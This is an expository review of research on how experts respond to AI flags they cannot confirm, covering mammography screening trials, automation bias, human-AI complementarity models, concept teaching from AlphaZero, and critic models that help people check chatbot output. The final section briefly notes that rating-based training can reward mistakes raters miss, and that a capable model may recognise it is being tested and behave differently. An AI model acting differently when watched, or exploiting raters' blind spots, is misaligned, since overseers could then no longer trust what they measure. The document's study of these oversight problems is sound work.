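After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and had a slightly lower recall rate. The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for mammograms already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, and several checks gave similar results. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were DCIS, a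 higher share than among the study's cancers overall, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial whose control group supplied the double-reading figures quoted earlier, gives stronger evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for about 105,900 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still made every decision.

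According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. In the following two years, 82 interval cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. Most of the extra cancers found by screening would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years, and only some of those would have become dangerous later. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

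MASAI shows that radiologists can work with an AI without recalling more healthy women. It doesn't show what they did when the AI marked an area that looked normal to them. Some of the gain may have come from giving high-risk mammograms a second reader, which helps even if both radiologists ignore the marks.

### What wrong advice does to experts

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used a fake AI so that the researchers could control when its advice was wrong. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. Twelve results were wrong: four cancers labelled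 normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal.

The researchers also told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 patients with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
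|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice from an AI led radiologists to miss cancers they had recognised on their own and to order scans they would otherwise have judged unnecessary. When the AI was right, they did better with it than without it.

The size of these effects is uncertain. One radiologist detected the deception, so the analysis covers five people. Each session therefore had only 20 readings of the four mislabelled cancers, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The boxes always came in the last session, when the radiologists had already seen the images three times, which may explain some of the improvement. Radiologists without AI wanted to scan about half of the eight healthy patients, so these were already doubtful cases. A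 false flag on an image that looks entirely normal might be less persuasive.

A missing flag can also mislead. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which the software failed to mark certain cancers. Only 21% of readers using the software recognised them, compared with 46% of those working without it.

The effect of keeping the result on file suggests that radiologists protect themselves as well as their patients. A radiologist who dismissed a flag is easier to blame if the flag is on record and the patient turns out to have cancer. But the effect was small, and it was statistically significant only for unnecessary scans.

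Concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues use an economic model to argue that following an AI can make an expert look less skilled, so a weak expert may reject good advice to seem competent. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports a similar worry among clinicians in the EAGLE trial, one of whom imagined a patient asking how such a good doctor could have missed the problem. Whether an expert follows too many flags or too few may depend partly on which mistake is more embarrassing.

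### Combining the flag with one's own judgement

Radiologists also find it hard to work out how likely a flag is to be right. Branch and colleagues gave 28 of them the base rate of breast cancer, an imaginary CAD system's error rates and its verdict on a mammogram they could not see. On average, the radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were 30 percentage points too high.

The base rate had no statistically significant effect on the radiologists' answers, though it should have had a large one. If a system finds every cancer and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, a flag means a 9% chance of cancer when the base rate is 0.5%, and a 51% chance when it is 5%. Some of the questions used false-alarm rates that no clinic would accept, and only three of the radiologists were mammography specialists. Still, their errors were large for people who had been given all the numbers.

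Radiologists can overestimate flags and still dismiss many of them, because they also see the image, and an image that looks normal can seem like strong evidence against the flag. In an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023, seeing an AI's probabilities alongside chest X-rays did not reliably improve radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the AI's probabilities and their own judgement as independent when they were not. Underweighting the AI makes an unconfirmed flag seem less likely to be right, while correlation neglect makes it seem more likely, so the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

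Radiologists often know that an AI tool disagrees with them but have no probability to work with. Lebovitz and colleagues published a study in 2022 of radiologists in three departments, which used AI for breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements, after taking the time to work out how those results related to their own reasoning. In the other two, the results made little difference to the final decision.

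Li and colleagues say this study shows that doctors tend to explain disagreements away. A radiologist might decide, for example, that the software has mistaken a scar for a tumour. That may be true, but the radiologist could find a similar explanation for almost any mark, just as a lingering smell could excuse almost any false alert by a police dog. The explanation is useful only if the radiologist would sometimes check it and find it wrong.

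A few useless flags can also make people less willing to act on the rest. One clinician in EAGLE received flags for patients already known to have heart disease and soon "started almost disregarding" them. Another was grateful for a flag on a problem they would have missed. In interviews, teams that had followed the most flags and teams that had followed the fewest showed no clear difference in their opinions of the tool.

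A clinic in Singapore set its chest X-ray AI to miss as little as possible, and the AI labelled 70% of 587 X-rays abnormal. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors there. The doctors trusted the AI more when it matched their own readings or the radiologists', but felt that it flagged too much. They often preferred to wait for the radiologist's report before acting on an "abnormal" result, which was sensible because the report usually took only an hour or two. Doctors found the AI more valuable when they were confident at reading X-rays, so less confident doctors may have benefited least, even though they most needed a second opinion.

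These difficulties are common outside medicine too. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

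*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a loss from an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%, so the people with help must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. MASAI's result is compatible with this pattern, because the trial compared radiologists with and without AI and never tested the AI alone.

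### Whether explanations help

An AI could explain its flags so that people can follow the good ones and reject the bad ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

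People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In a pilot experiment, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this effect, probably because it made people consider the alternative, but they were less accurate overall than with highlights for one answer. Participants could also read the whole review and check the explanation against it, which someone with a flag they cannot confirm is unable to do.

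Experts can respond differently to the same AI. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an AI that recommended treatments for sepsis. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but no more likely to follow its recommendations. Some ignored the AI throughout, and others relied on it for part of every decision. Many negotiated, accepting one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying another. The study cannot show who was right, because nobody knew the best treatment for each patient.

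The economic model by Li and colleagues helps explain when reasons persuade people. Each case has two features, such as two spots on an image. One indicates the correct answer and the other is irrelevant, but nobody knows for certain which. The expert and the AI can each overlook a feature or misjudge which one matters. The expert makes a decision, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again.

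If the AI points to a decisive feature that the expert overlooked, the expert changes their mind, because admitting an oversight does not require them to give up their view of what matters. If both saw the same features but weighed them differently, the expert defers only if they are sufficiently worse than the AI at weighing evidence.

When the AI gives no reasons, an expert who disagrees with it has to guess whether they overlooked something or weighed the same features differently. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of disagreements of the first kind and 40% of the second. If both kinds are equally common, an unexplained recommendation has a 60% chance of being right. An expert who follows any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong would therefore follow all of them. If the AI gave its reasons, the same expert would follow only the recommendations that point to an oversight, so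 the expert follows the AI more often when it gives no reasons.

Persuading experts to follow the AI more often does not always improve their decisions. Among 100 such disagreements, following every recommendation leads to 60 correct decisions. When the AI gives reasons, the expert follows the 50 recommendations that point to an oversight and gets 40 right, then keeps their own view in the other 50 and gets 30 right, for a total of 70. Li and colleagues find that hiding reasons can improve decisions when experts worry about their reputations. Skilled experts follow the AI more often when its reasons are hidden, so following it is no longer a sign of low skill. Hiding reasons can also encourage an expert to gather more evidence, for instance by ordering a confirmatory test, because the AI has cited no evidence to rely on.

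In the model, experts accept an overlooked feature once the AI points it out. Real experts may look where the AI points and still not see the feature. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* reports on 117 cases in which a reader missed a lesion on a chest X-ray and later had a chance to reconsider it with software. Readers accepted 74% of the distinct lesions but only 55% of the obscure ones. Experts and non-experts both accepted about two thirds. Pointing out a feature works best when people can recognise it once they look, so explanations are least useful for the flags that most need them.

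### What helps

How people respond to flags depends heavily on how many are false. Older CAD software marked most healthy women's mammograms, and radiologists learnt to reject nearly everything. PRAIM's software flagged about one mammogram in 65, and radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with these alerts, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither an alert nor a normal tag. A stricter threshold will miss some cancers, but people are more likely to act on the flags that remain.

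Another sensible precaution is to ask for the human's judgement before showing the AI's. In Bernstein's experiment, the radiologists saw the AI's verdict along with the image and did not have to give their own judgement first. In PRAIM, they had to finish their own reading before an alert appeared, which Eisemann and colleagues argue limits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. The study did not compare this with showing alerts from the start. The first reading was also not completely independent, because radiologists could already see which mammograms were tagged normal. Radiologists using older CAD software also read the images first, so reading first is not enough on its own.

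Stating the AI's confidence helps people decide when to trust it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. They trusted the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. If the cases that confuse the AI also confuse the human, a human warned of low confidence has no better judgment to use instead.

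For an unconfirmed flag, the AI's general confidence is less useful than the share of flags that prove right after a human has found nothing. PRAIM's software could show a radiologist that at least 9 in 100 of its alerts on mammograms read as normal had led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists would then not have to do the calculation that Branch's participants found hard. If a second look also finds nothing, the figure would be lower, and measuring it requires following up the rejected alerts.

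Radiologists cannot learn from their own experience how many of the alerts they reject are cancers. In PRAIM, about 110 radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts over some 20 months, or roughly ten each. If 3% of those alerts were cancers, at least two thirds of the radiologists would never have wrongly rejected one, and could easily conclude that their judgement was perfect. Practice with the software may not be enough either, since the six readers of chest X-rays dismissed as many correct marks in the second half of their training as in the first.

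A screening programme can instead pool the outcomes of all the flags its radiologists rejected and report them back to everyone. To do this it must keep the flags, but Bernstein's results suggest that keeping them in the patient's file may make radiologists too cautious. Storing them separately for quality control might avoid some of this effect, if the law allows it. The feedback should include rejected flags that turned out to be false as well as missed cancers, because radiologists who hear only about their misses would probably start recalling too many healthy women.

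## Whether the aid should reason like its user

Feedback can improve how people respond to an aid, but developers can also change the aid itself. Training it to judge cases as its user does would make it easy to believe, but an aid that misses the same cancers as the radiologist cannot help find them. An aid that makes different mistakes could find many of the cancers the radiologist misses, but only by marking mammograms that look normal to the radiologist, who may then dismiss the marks.

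### What complementarity requires

Complementarity means that human and machine together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal definition. Take a set of cases with known answers, and let L be the average error of the human, the AI or the team on those cases. The team achieves complementarity if

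L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the human and the aid disagreed on 50. The human was right on 30 of these and the aid on 20. Where they agree, the team has only one answer to choose from, so any gain must come from the 50 disagreements. Always siding with the human gives 960 correct answers, and tossing a coin for each disagreement gives about 955. If the human can work out who is right in 40 of the 50, the team gets 970 right and achieves complementarity.

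More generally, let h be the share of cases on which only the human is right, a the share on which only the aid is right, and s the share of disagreements that the team settles correctly. Besides the cases that both get wrong, the human errs on a, the aid errs on h, and the team errs on (1 − s) × (h + a). The team therefore does better than both when

s > max(h, a) / (h + a)

If h or a is zero, the right side is 1 and no team can exceed it, so each party must sometimes be right where the other is wrong. The team must also settle disagreements better than it would by always siding with the more accurate party, which in the example means settling more than 60% of them correctly. An overseer who can't confirm a flag may easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because looking at the case doesn't reveal who is right.

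In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) reports a similar result by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. In their framework, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Ferrario prefers a stricter benchmark, the better of the two answers on each case, and proves that a team that only chooses between the two answers can never beat it. This benchmark seems too strict for flags, since even an overseer who settled all 50 disagreements correctly would not beat it. It makes more sense for estimates of a quantity. If a tumour measures 10 mm, and the human estimates 8 mm and the AI 13 mm, their average of 10.5 mm is closer than either estimate.

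Complementarity has limits as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán point out that it can only be calculated once the truth is known, so an overseer cannot use it to decide whom to believe about the case at hand. It also compares the team only with its own members, so a team that is right half the time achieves complementarity if each member alone is right 40% of the time.

A single accuracy figure also combines how often the AI undermines a correct human judgement with how often it recovers an answer that the human missed. In the example, the overseer could reach 970 by accepting 18 of the aid's 20 correct answers and 8 of its 30 wrong ones, or by accepting 12 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. A cancer clinic might prefer the first because it corrects more mistakes, even though it also spoils more correct judgements. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani,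 Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) measures the two effects separately and lets users limit how often the AI undermines correct judgements and how often it fails to recover missed answers. Its method kept to the limits in simulated medical diagnosis and in an experiment where people solved picture puzzles.

### A model of agreement and trust

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, by Hasan Amin, Ming Yin and Rajiv Khanna, uses a simple model to describe the conflict between trust and usefulness. In this model, people keep their own answer when they are confident, whatever the aid says. When they are unsure, they follow the aid with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. If an aid contradicts someone on 30% of the cases they feel sure about, they follow it 70% of the time when unsure.

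This rule has some experimental support. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who had no information about a model's accuracy relied on it more if it agreed with them where they were confident. The effect changed once they learnt how well the model did overall.

The team's error follows directly. On the unsure cases, let e(H) be the human's error rate and e(A) the aid's. Let d be the rate at which the aid disagrees with the human on the confident cases. The human follows the aid with probability 1 − d and otherwise keeps their own answer, so

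team error when unsure = (1 − d) × e(A) + d × e(H) = e(A) + d × (e(H) − e(A))

Suppose that on cases where a person is unsure, the person errs 40% of the time and the aid 10%. If the aid always agrees with the person on the confident cases, the person always follows it on the unsure ones, and the team errs on 10% of those. If the aid disagrees on 30% of the confident cases, the person ignores it on 30% of the unsure ones, and the team errs on 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 19% of those, even though the aid's advice on them is just as good. If half of all cases are unsure and the person errs on 5% of the others, the team's overall error is 7.5% in the first situation and 12% in the second.

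The ideal aid in this model agrees with its users where they are confident and is as accurate as possible where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that as developers adjust a single model towards the best possible agreement, the accuracy lost on the unsure cases for each further gain in agreement grows without limit. The theorem covers simple models such as logistic regression and applies only when the two goals pull the model in opposite directions. The rate of loss rises faster if people are often wrong when they feel confident.

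Near the point of best agreement, there is almost no agreement left to gain, so the loss on the other goal per unit gained becomes enormous. This happens with almost any two conflicting goals, so "without limit" is less serious than it sounds. The theorem is a good reason not to pursue the last bit of agreement, but a reasonable compromise may still work well.

Amin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with simulated college admissions. Test scores predict better for privileged applicants, about whom the admissions committee is confident, and school grades predict better for the rest. A single formula that weighs scores and grades the same way for everyone has to be a compromise. But the single model used only scores and grades, while the alternative also used each applicant's group. A single model given the group could have learnt a separate rule for each, so the simulation doesn't show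 that one model is never enough.

Their remedy is to train two models, one to agree with people where people are confident and the other to be accurate where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the users, using 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 of the photographs to estimate how often a person would be right and how confident they would be. The simulated user alone was right on 65.1% of the photographs.

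| Aid | Aid alone | Human with aid | Better than both alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% | No |
| Trained only to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% | No |
| Trained only for unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% | Yes |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% | Yes |
| Two models, switching by their confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% | No |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained for the team's result, which are differences of 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points in accuracy. The simulated users followed the aid by the same rule that the system was designed for, so real people might benefit less. Part of the gain may come from using two networks instead of one.

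The switching system does not achieve complementarity, because it would be right more often without the human. Two weaker aids do achieve it, but with lower team accuracy. If a person has to make the final decision, a team that is right 75% of the time is still better than one that is right 71%. Complementarity is therefore a poor way to choose between aids, though it does show whether the human improves the answers.

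### Trust that the aid has not earned

An aid trained to agree with its users can gain trust that it doesn't deserve. In the model, people's willingness to follow the aid depends only on how often it agrees with them, even when they are wrong. Suppose the human is right on 70% of the confident cases. An aid that is always right on those cases disagrees with the human on 30% of them, and this disagreement leads to the 19% error rate on the unsure cases. If the aid instead copies all the human's mistakes, it gets full trust, and the error rate on the unsure cases falls to 10%.

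Full trust is harmful if the aid gives poor advice on the cases where the human is unsure. Suppose the aid errs on 50% of those cases and the human on 40%. If the aid always agrees with the human on the other cases, the team's error rate on the unsure ones is 50%. If it disagrees on 30% of the other cases, the rate is 47%, because people ignore some of the bad advice. This happened in the simulation with photographs, where the aid trained only to agree brought the team's accuracy down to 60.7%, below the human's 65.1%. The simulated users trusted the aid because of its answers on cases they were sure about, then followed it on cases where it was worse than they were.

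Agreement with the user can be evidence of an aid's skill. If a radiologist is almost always right about large, obvious tumours, an aid that misses them is probably a bad one. But agreement is much weaker evidence once developers have trained the aid to produce it. In the switching system, one model gives the same answers as users about everyday objects, and a different model then advises them on dog breeds. Users who knew this would have little reason to trust the second model because of the first.

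Amin and colleagues do not answer this objection. They use "trust" to mean a willingness to follow the aid, and do not ask whether the aid deserves it. They could reply that people benefit from trusting an aid that is better than they are on the unsure cases, but developers who know that it is better can tell users how often it has been right on such cases. Lu and Yin's result suggests that people pay attention to this kind of information, and providing it doesn't require the aid to repeat anyone's mistakes.

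The model's assumption that people never follow the aid when they are confident is a bigger problem for unconfirmable flags. It implies that flags on confidently cleared cases are useless, so removing them all would do no harm and would increase trust. But in the German PRAIM study, radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts on mammograms they had already read as normal, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They may have been unsure about some of those mammograms, but an aid trained to agree with their confident readings would probably have withheld some of the alerts that led to those diagnoses.

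### Networks that represent images as people do

An aid can represent a case in a similar way to its user without giving the same answers. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its representation, and treats two images as similar if their lists are close together. Researchers can compare this with human judgement by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. A person given a sheep, a tapir and a birthday cake will pick the cake, but a network may pick one of the animals because the other two pictures share a background colour.

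In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained networks to make these choices more like people do. They adjusted one network to fit a large collection of human choices, used it to generate a much larger set of artificial choices, and trained other networks on those. The retrained networks matched people's choices and uncertainty more closely. They also did better at several ordinary tasks, such as learning from a few examples and classifying images unlike those in their training data.

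Greater similarity to people does not always improve a model, though. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared how well 491 image networks learnt new categories from a handful of examples. The relationship with similarity to people was U-shaped, with very similar and very different networks learning best and those in between learning worst. The highly similar networks also performed better on altered or unusual images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary.

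Making an aid's judgments more like a person's can also remove useful detail. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that simply fitting a network to human choices damaged the fine distinctions between closely related images and made it worse at other tasks. They got better results by changing only how the network arranged broad categories while preserving the fine distinctions within them.

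These fine distinctions matter most for flags that people cannot confirm. Suppose two mammograms look identical to radiologists, but one contains a tumour that only the aid can detect. Training the aid to judge similarity as radiologists do would make its representations of the two images more alike, and it could lose the ability to detect the tumour. The studies of similarity used mostly everyday photographs, so they don't show how often this would happen in medicine. They do suggest that the aid should share its user's broad concepts, such as "calcification" or "scar", but keep any finer distinctions that predict the outcome. It could then explain many of its flags in familiar terms and still detect some things its user would miss.

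### Teaching people what the machine has learnt

Developers can try to teach the user what the aid has learnt instead of making the aid more like its user. Chess is a good place to try this because programs are much stronger than any human player. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learnt chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network still came to contain many concepts that human players use. This overlap suggests that people may be able to learn some of the program's other concepts.

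Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people but that people could learn. They worked in three steps:

1. Compare AlphaZero's internal numbers along the lines of play it preferred with those along lines it rejected, and find patterns that separate the two.
2. Keep the patterns that a weaker version of the program can learn from example positions.
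3. Keep those that are more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of games between people.

Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* gives their scores before and after they saw AlphaZero's moves.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
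|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved only a few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the fourth player gained a single puzzle, and the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final stage.

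An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play. The scores show that the grandmasters learnt to predict AlphaZero better, which is not quite the same as playing better. In chess the difference is probably small, because AlphaZero's moves are usually very good and a player can follow a line to see why it works. In medicine, an aid's answers are a much less reliable standard, so a radiologist who learns to predict its flags may only have learnt to repeat its mistakes.

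Networks that recognise a patient's sex from a retinal photograph offer a better test, because medical records show the right answer. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such a network to find out what people could learn to look for. They studied maps of the image regions that influenced its answers and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. When they measured these in a new set of photographs, 9 of the differences appeared, and 5 of those 9 appeared again in another set. In men, for example, the area around the optic disc was darker and the blood vessels had more branches.

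The researchers taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who started at chance and did significantly better after training. People can therefore learn to see at least part of a cue that only a network could use before. The colour result also fits *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, which reports higher green and blue intensities in women's photographs.

The 9 differences that failed one of the two checks are a reason not to teach people whatever an explanation seems to show. Maps from different networks also highlight different parts of the eye. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, describes one network that relied on the area around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and another that relied on the optic disc. The first was the model in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from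 retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the review, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from an outside source. Some of what it had learnt evidently did not apply to those photographs, and a person who had learnt the same cues might have the same problem.

If the teaching works, the overseer can check flags that they could not confirm before. A radiologist who has learnt to see a faint distortion can look for it at the marked place and dismiss the flag if it is absent. But the radiologist and the aid then rely on the same cue, so they are more likely to make the same errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. If the cue is a grain that the scanner's software adds, the radiologist will see it and confirm a false flag. A new cue therefore needs checking against biopsies or other outside evidence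 before it is taught, preferably on images from several scanners.

Teaching also takes time, and some cues may be too faint or too complicated for anyone to learn. A pattern spread across thousands of pixels could predict cancer well without matching anything a person could describe. Even for retinal photographs, simple measurements of the blood vessels and the optic disc predict sex much less accurately than the best network does.

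### Engines built for weaker partners

An aid can also adjust its advice to what its partner can do with it. A strong chess move doesn't help if the partner has to play the next one and doesn't understand the idea behind it. Suppose a risky move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the partner finds the right follow-up and a 20% chance otherwise, and the partner finds it 40% of the time. The team's chance of winning is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. A safer move that gives a 60% chance whatever the partner does is better for the team, although a strong player working alone would choose the risky one.

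Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines that take their partner's weaknesses into account and tested them in two team games. In one, chance decides before each move whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In the other, called hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. The weak partners were versions of Maia, an engine trained to predict the moves of human amateurs. Teams with the new engines beat teams with a conventional engine that was much stronger at ordinary chess.

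So an engine's usefulness as a partner depends on more than its strength. But no people played in these games, and Maia's mistakes are more predictable than those of a person who gets tired or changes plan. The opposing teams also had a weak member, so the new engines may have won partly by setting traps for that player, a tactic with no equivalent in a hospital.

An aid in a screening clinic could likewise choose its flags to suit radiologists' current habits. Suppose flags on visible spots have a 5% chance of being right and radiologists follow up 60% of them, while flags on normal-looking tissue have an 8% chance of being right and radiologists follow up 20%. If every follow-up of a true flag finds the cancer, 1,000 flags on visible spots lead to 30 diagnoses and 1,000 on normal-looking tissue lead to 16, so the aid would show only the visible spots. If the clinic instead sent every woman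 with a flag on normal-looking tissue for an MRI scan, and the scan detected 90% of cancers, 1,000 flags would lead to 72 diagnoses. This would require 1,000 scans, but the aid could show its most useful flags without depending on radiologists to believe them.

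## When the thing being checked is itself an AI

A missed tumour usually becomes apparent within a few years, so a hospital can eventually learn which flags were right. AI developers often get no such confirmation when they check their own models' output. They train chatbots partly on human ratings of the model's answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters overlook a type of mistake, training can reward it. Many answers are now so long or technical that raters miss many mistakes, so developers give the raters a second AI that points out possible faults.

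A false sentence in a summary may never cause trouble that anyone traces back to it, so people may never learn whether a flag was correct. The checker may also share the errors of the model it checks, because both learnt from similar text and sometimes began as the same network. Unlike a tumour, a capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

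### Critic models

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a story is set in the video game Minecraft, but the summary describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the game, and anyone can confirm this by rereading the story.

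People found about 50% more faults when they had the model's critiques. In summaries that someone had written to mislead, they also found the intended fault 50% more often. Most of the faults they listed came directly from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as unaided people found faults, so they must have added only about half that number themselves. Some of the critiques probably covered faults they would have noticed anyway.

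The method depends on a criticism being easier to check than the whole answer. That was true of the Minecraft summary, but Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques. Such a model might correctly mark a summary as flawed without offering any criticism that a person could check.

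Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Programmers were paid to plant subtle bugs and describe them, so the researchers had an answer key for those bugs. Other programmers from the same group, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes each time. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did.

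One of its comments was about a program that was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir". The program checked only that a file's location began with those characters, so it would also open files in a neighbouring folder, "/safedir-old". A programmer can confirm this flag in seconds.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and it made more trivial complaints than people did. When reviewers started from its critique, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Reviewers working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than it did, but more than people working alone. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false flags, which they could do only when they could tell that a reported bug was false.

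Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance, as a hospital can change the cut-off for a screening aid, but they didn't know which balance was best for training.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check, second reviewers who saw no critique gave a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The critic probably found real faults, but some of the difference could be due to persuasion, because these answers had no planted bugs against which to check its reports.

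### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Persuasion is easier to measure when researchers know which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

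The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several paid online raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

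They then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and gave a tenth group no help. The table compares some of those nine groups with the tenth on the 280 uncertain sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean statistically significant differences in accuracy.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
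| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

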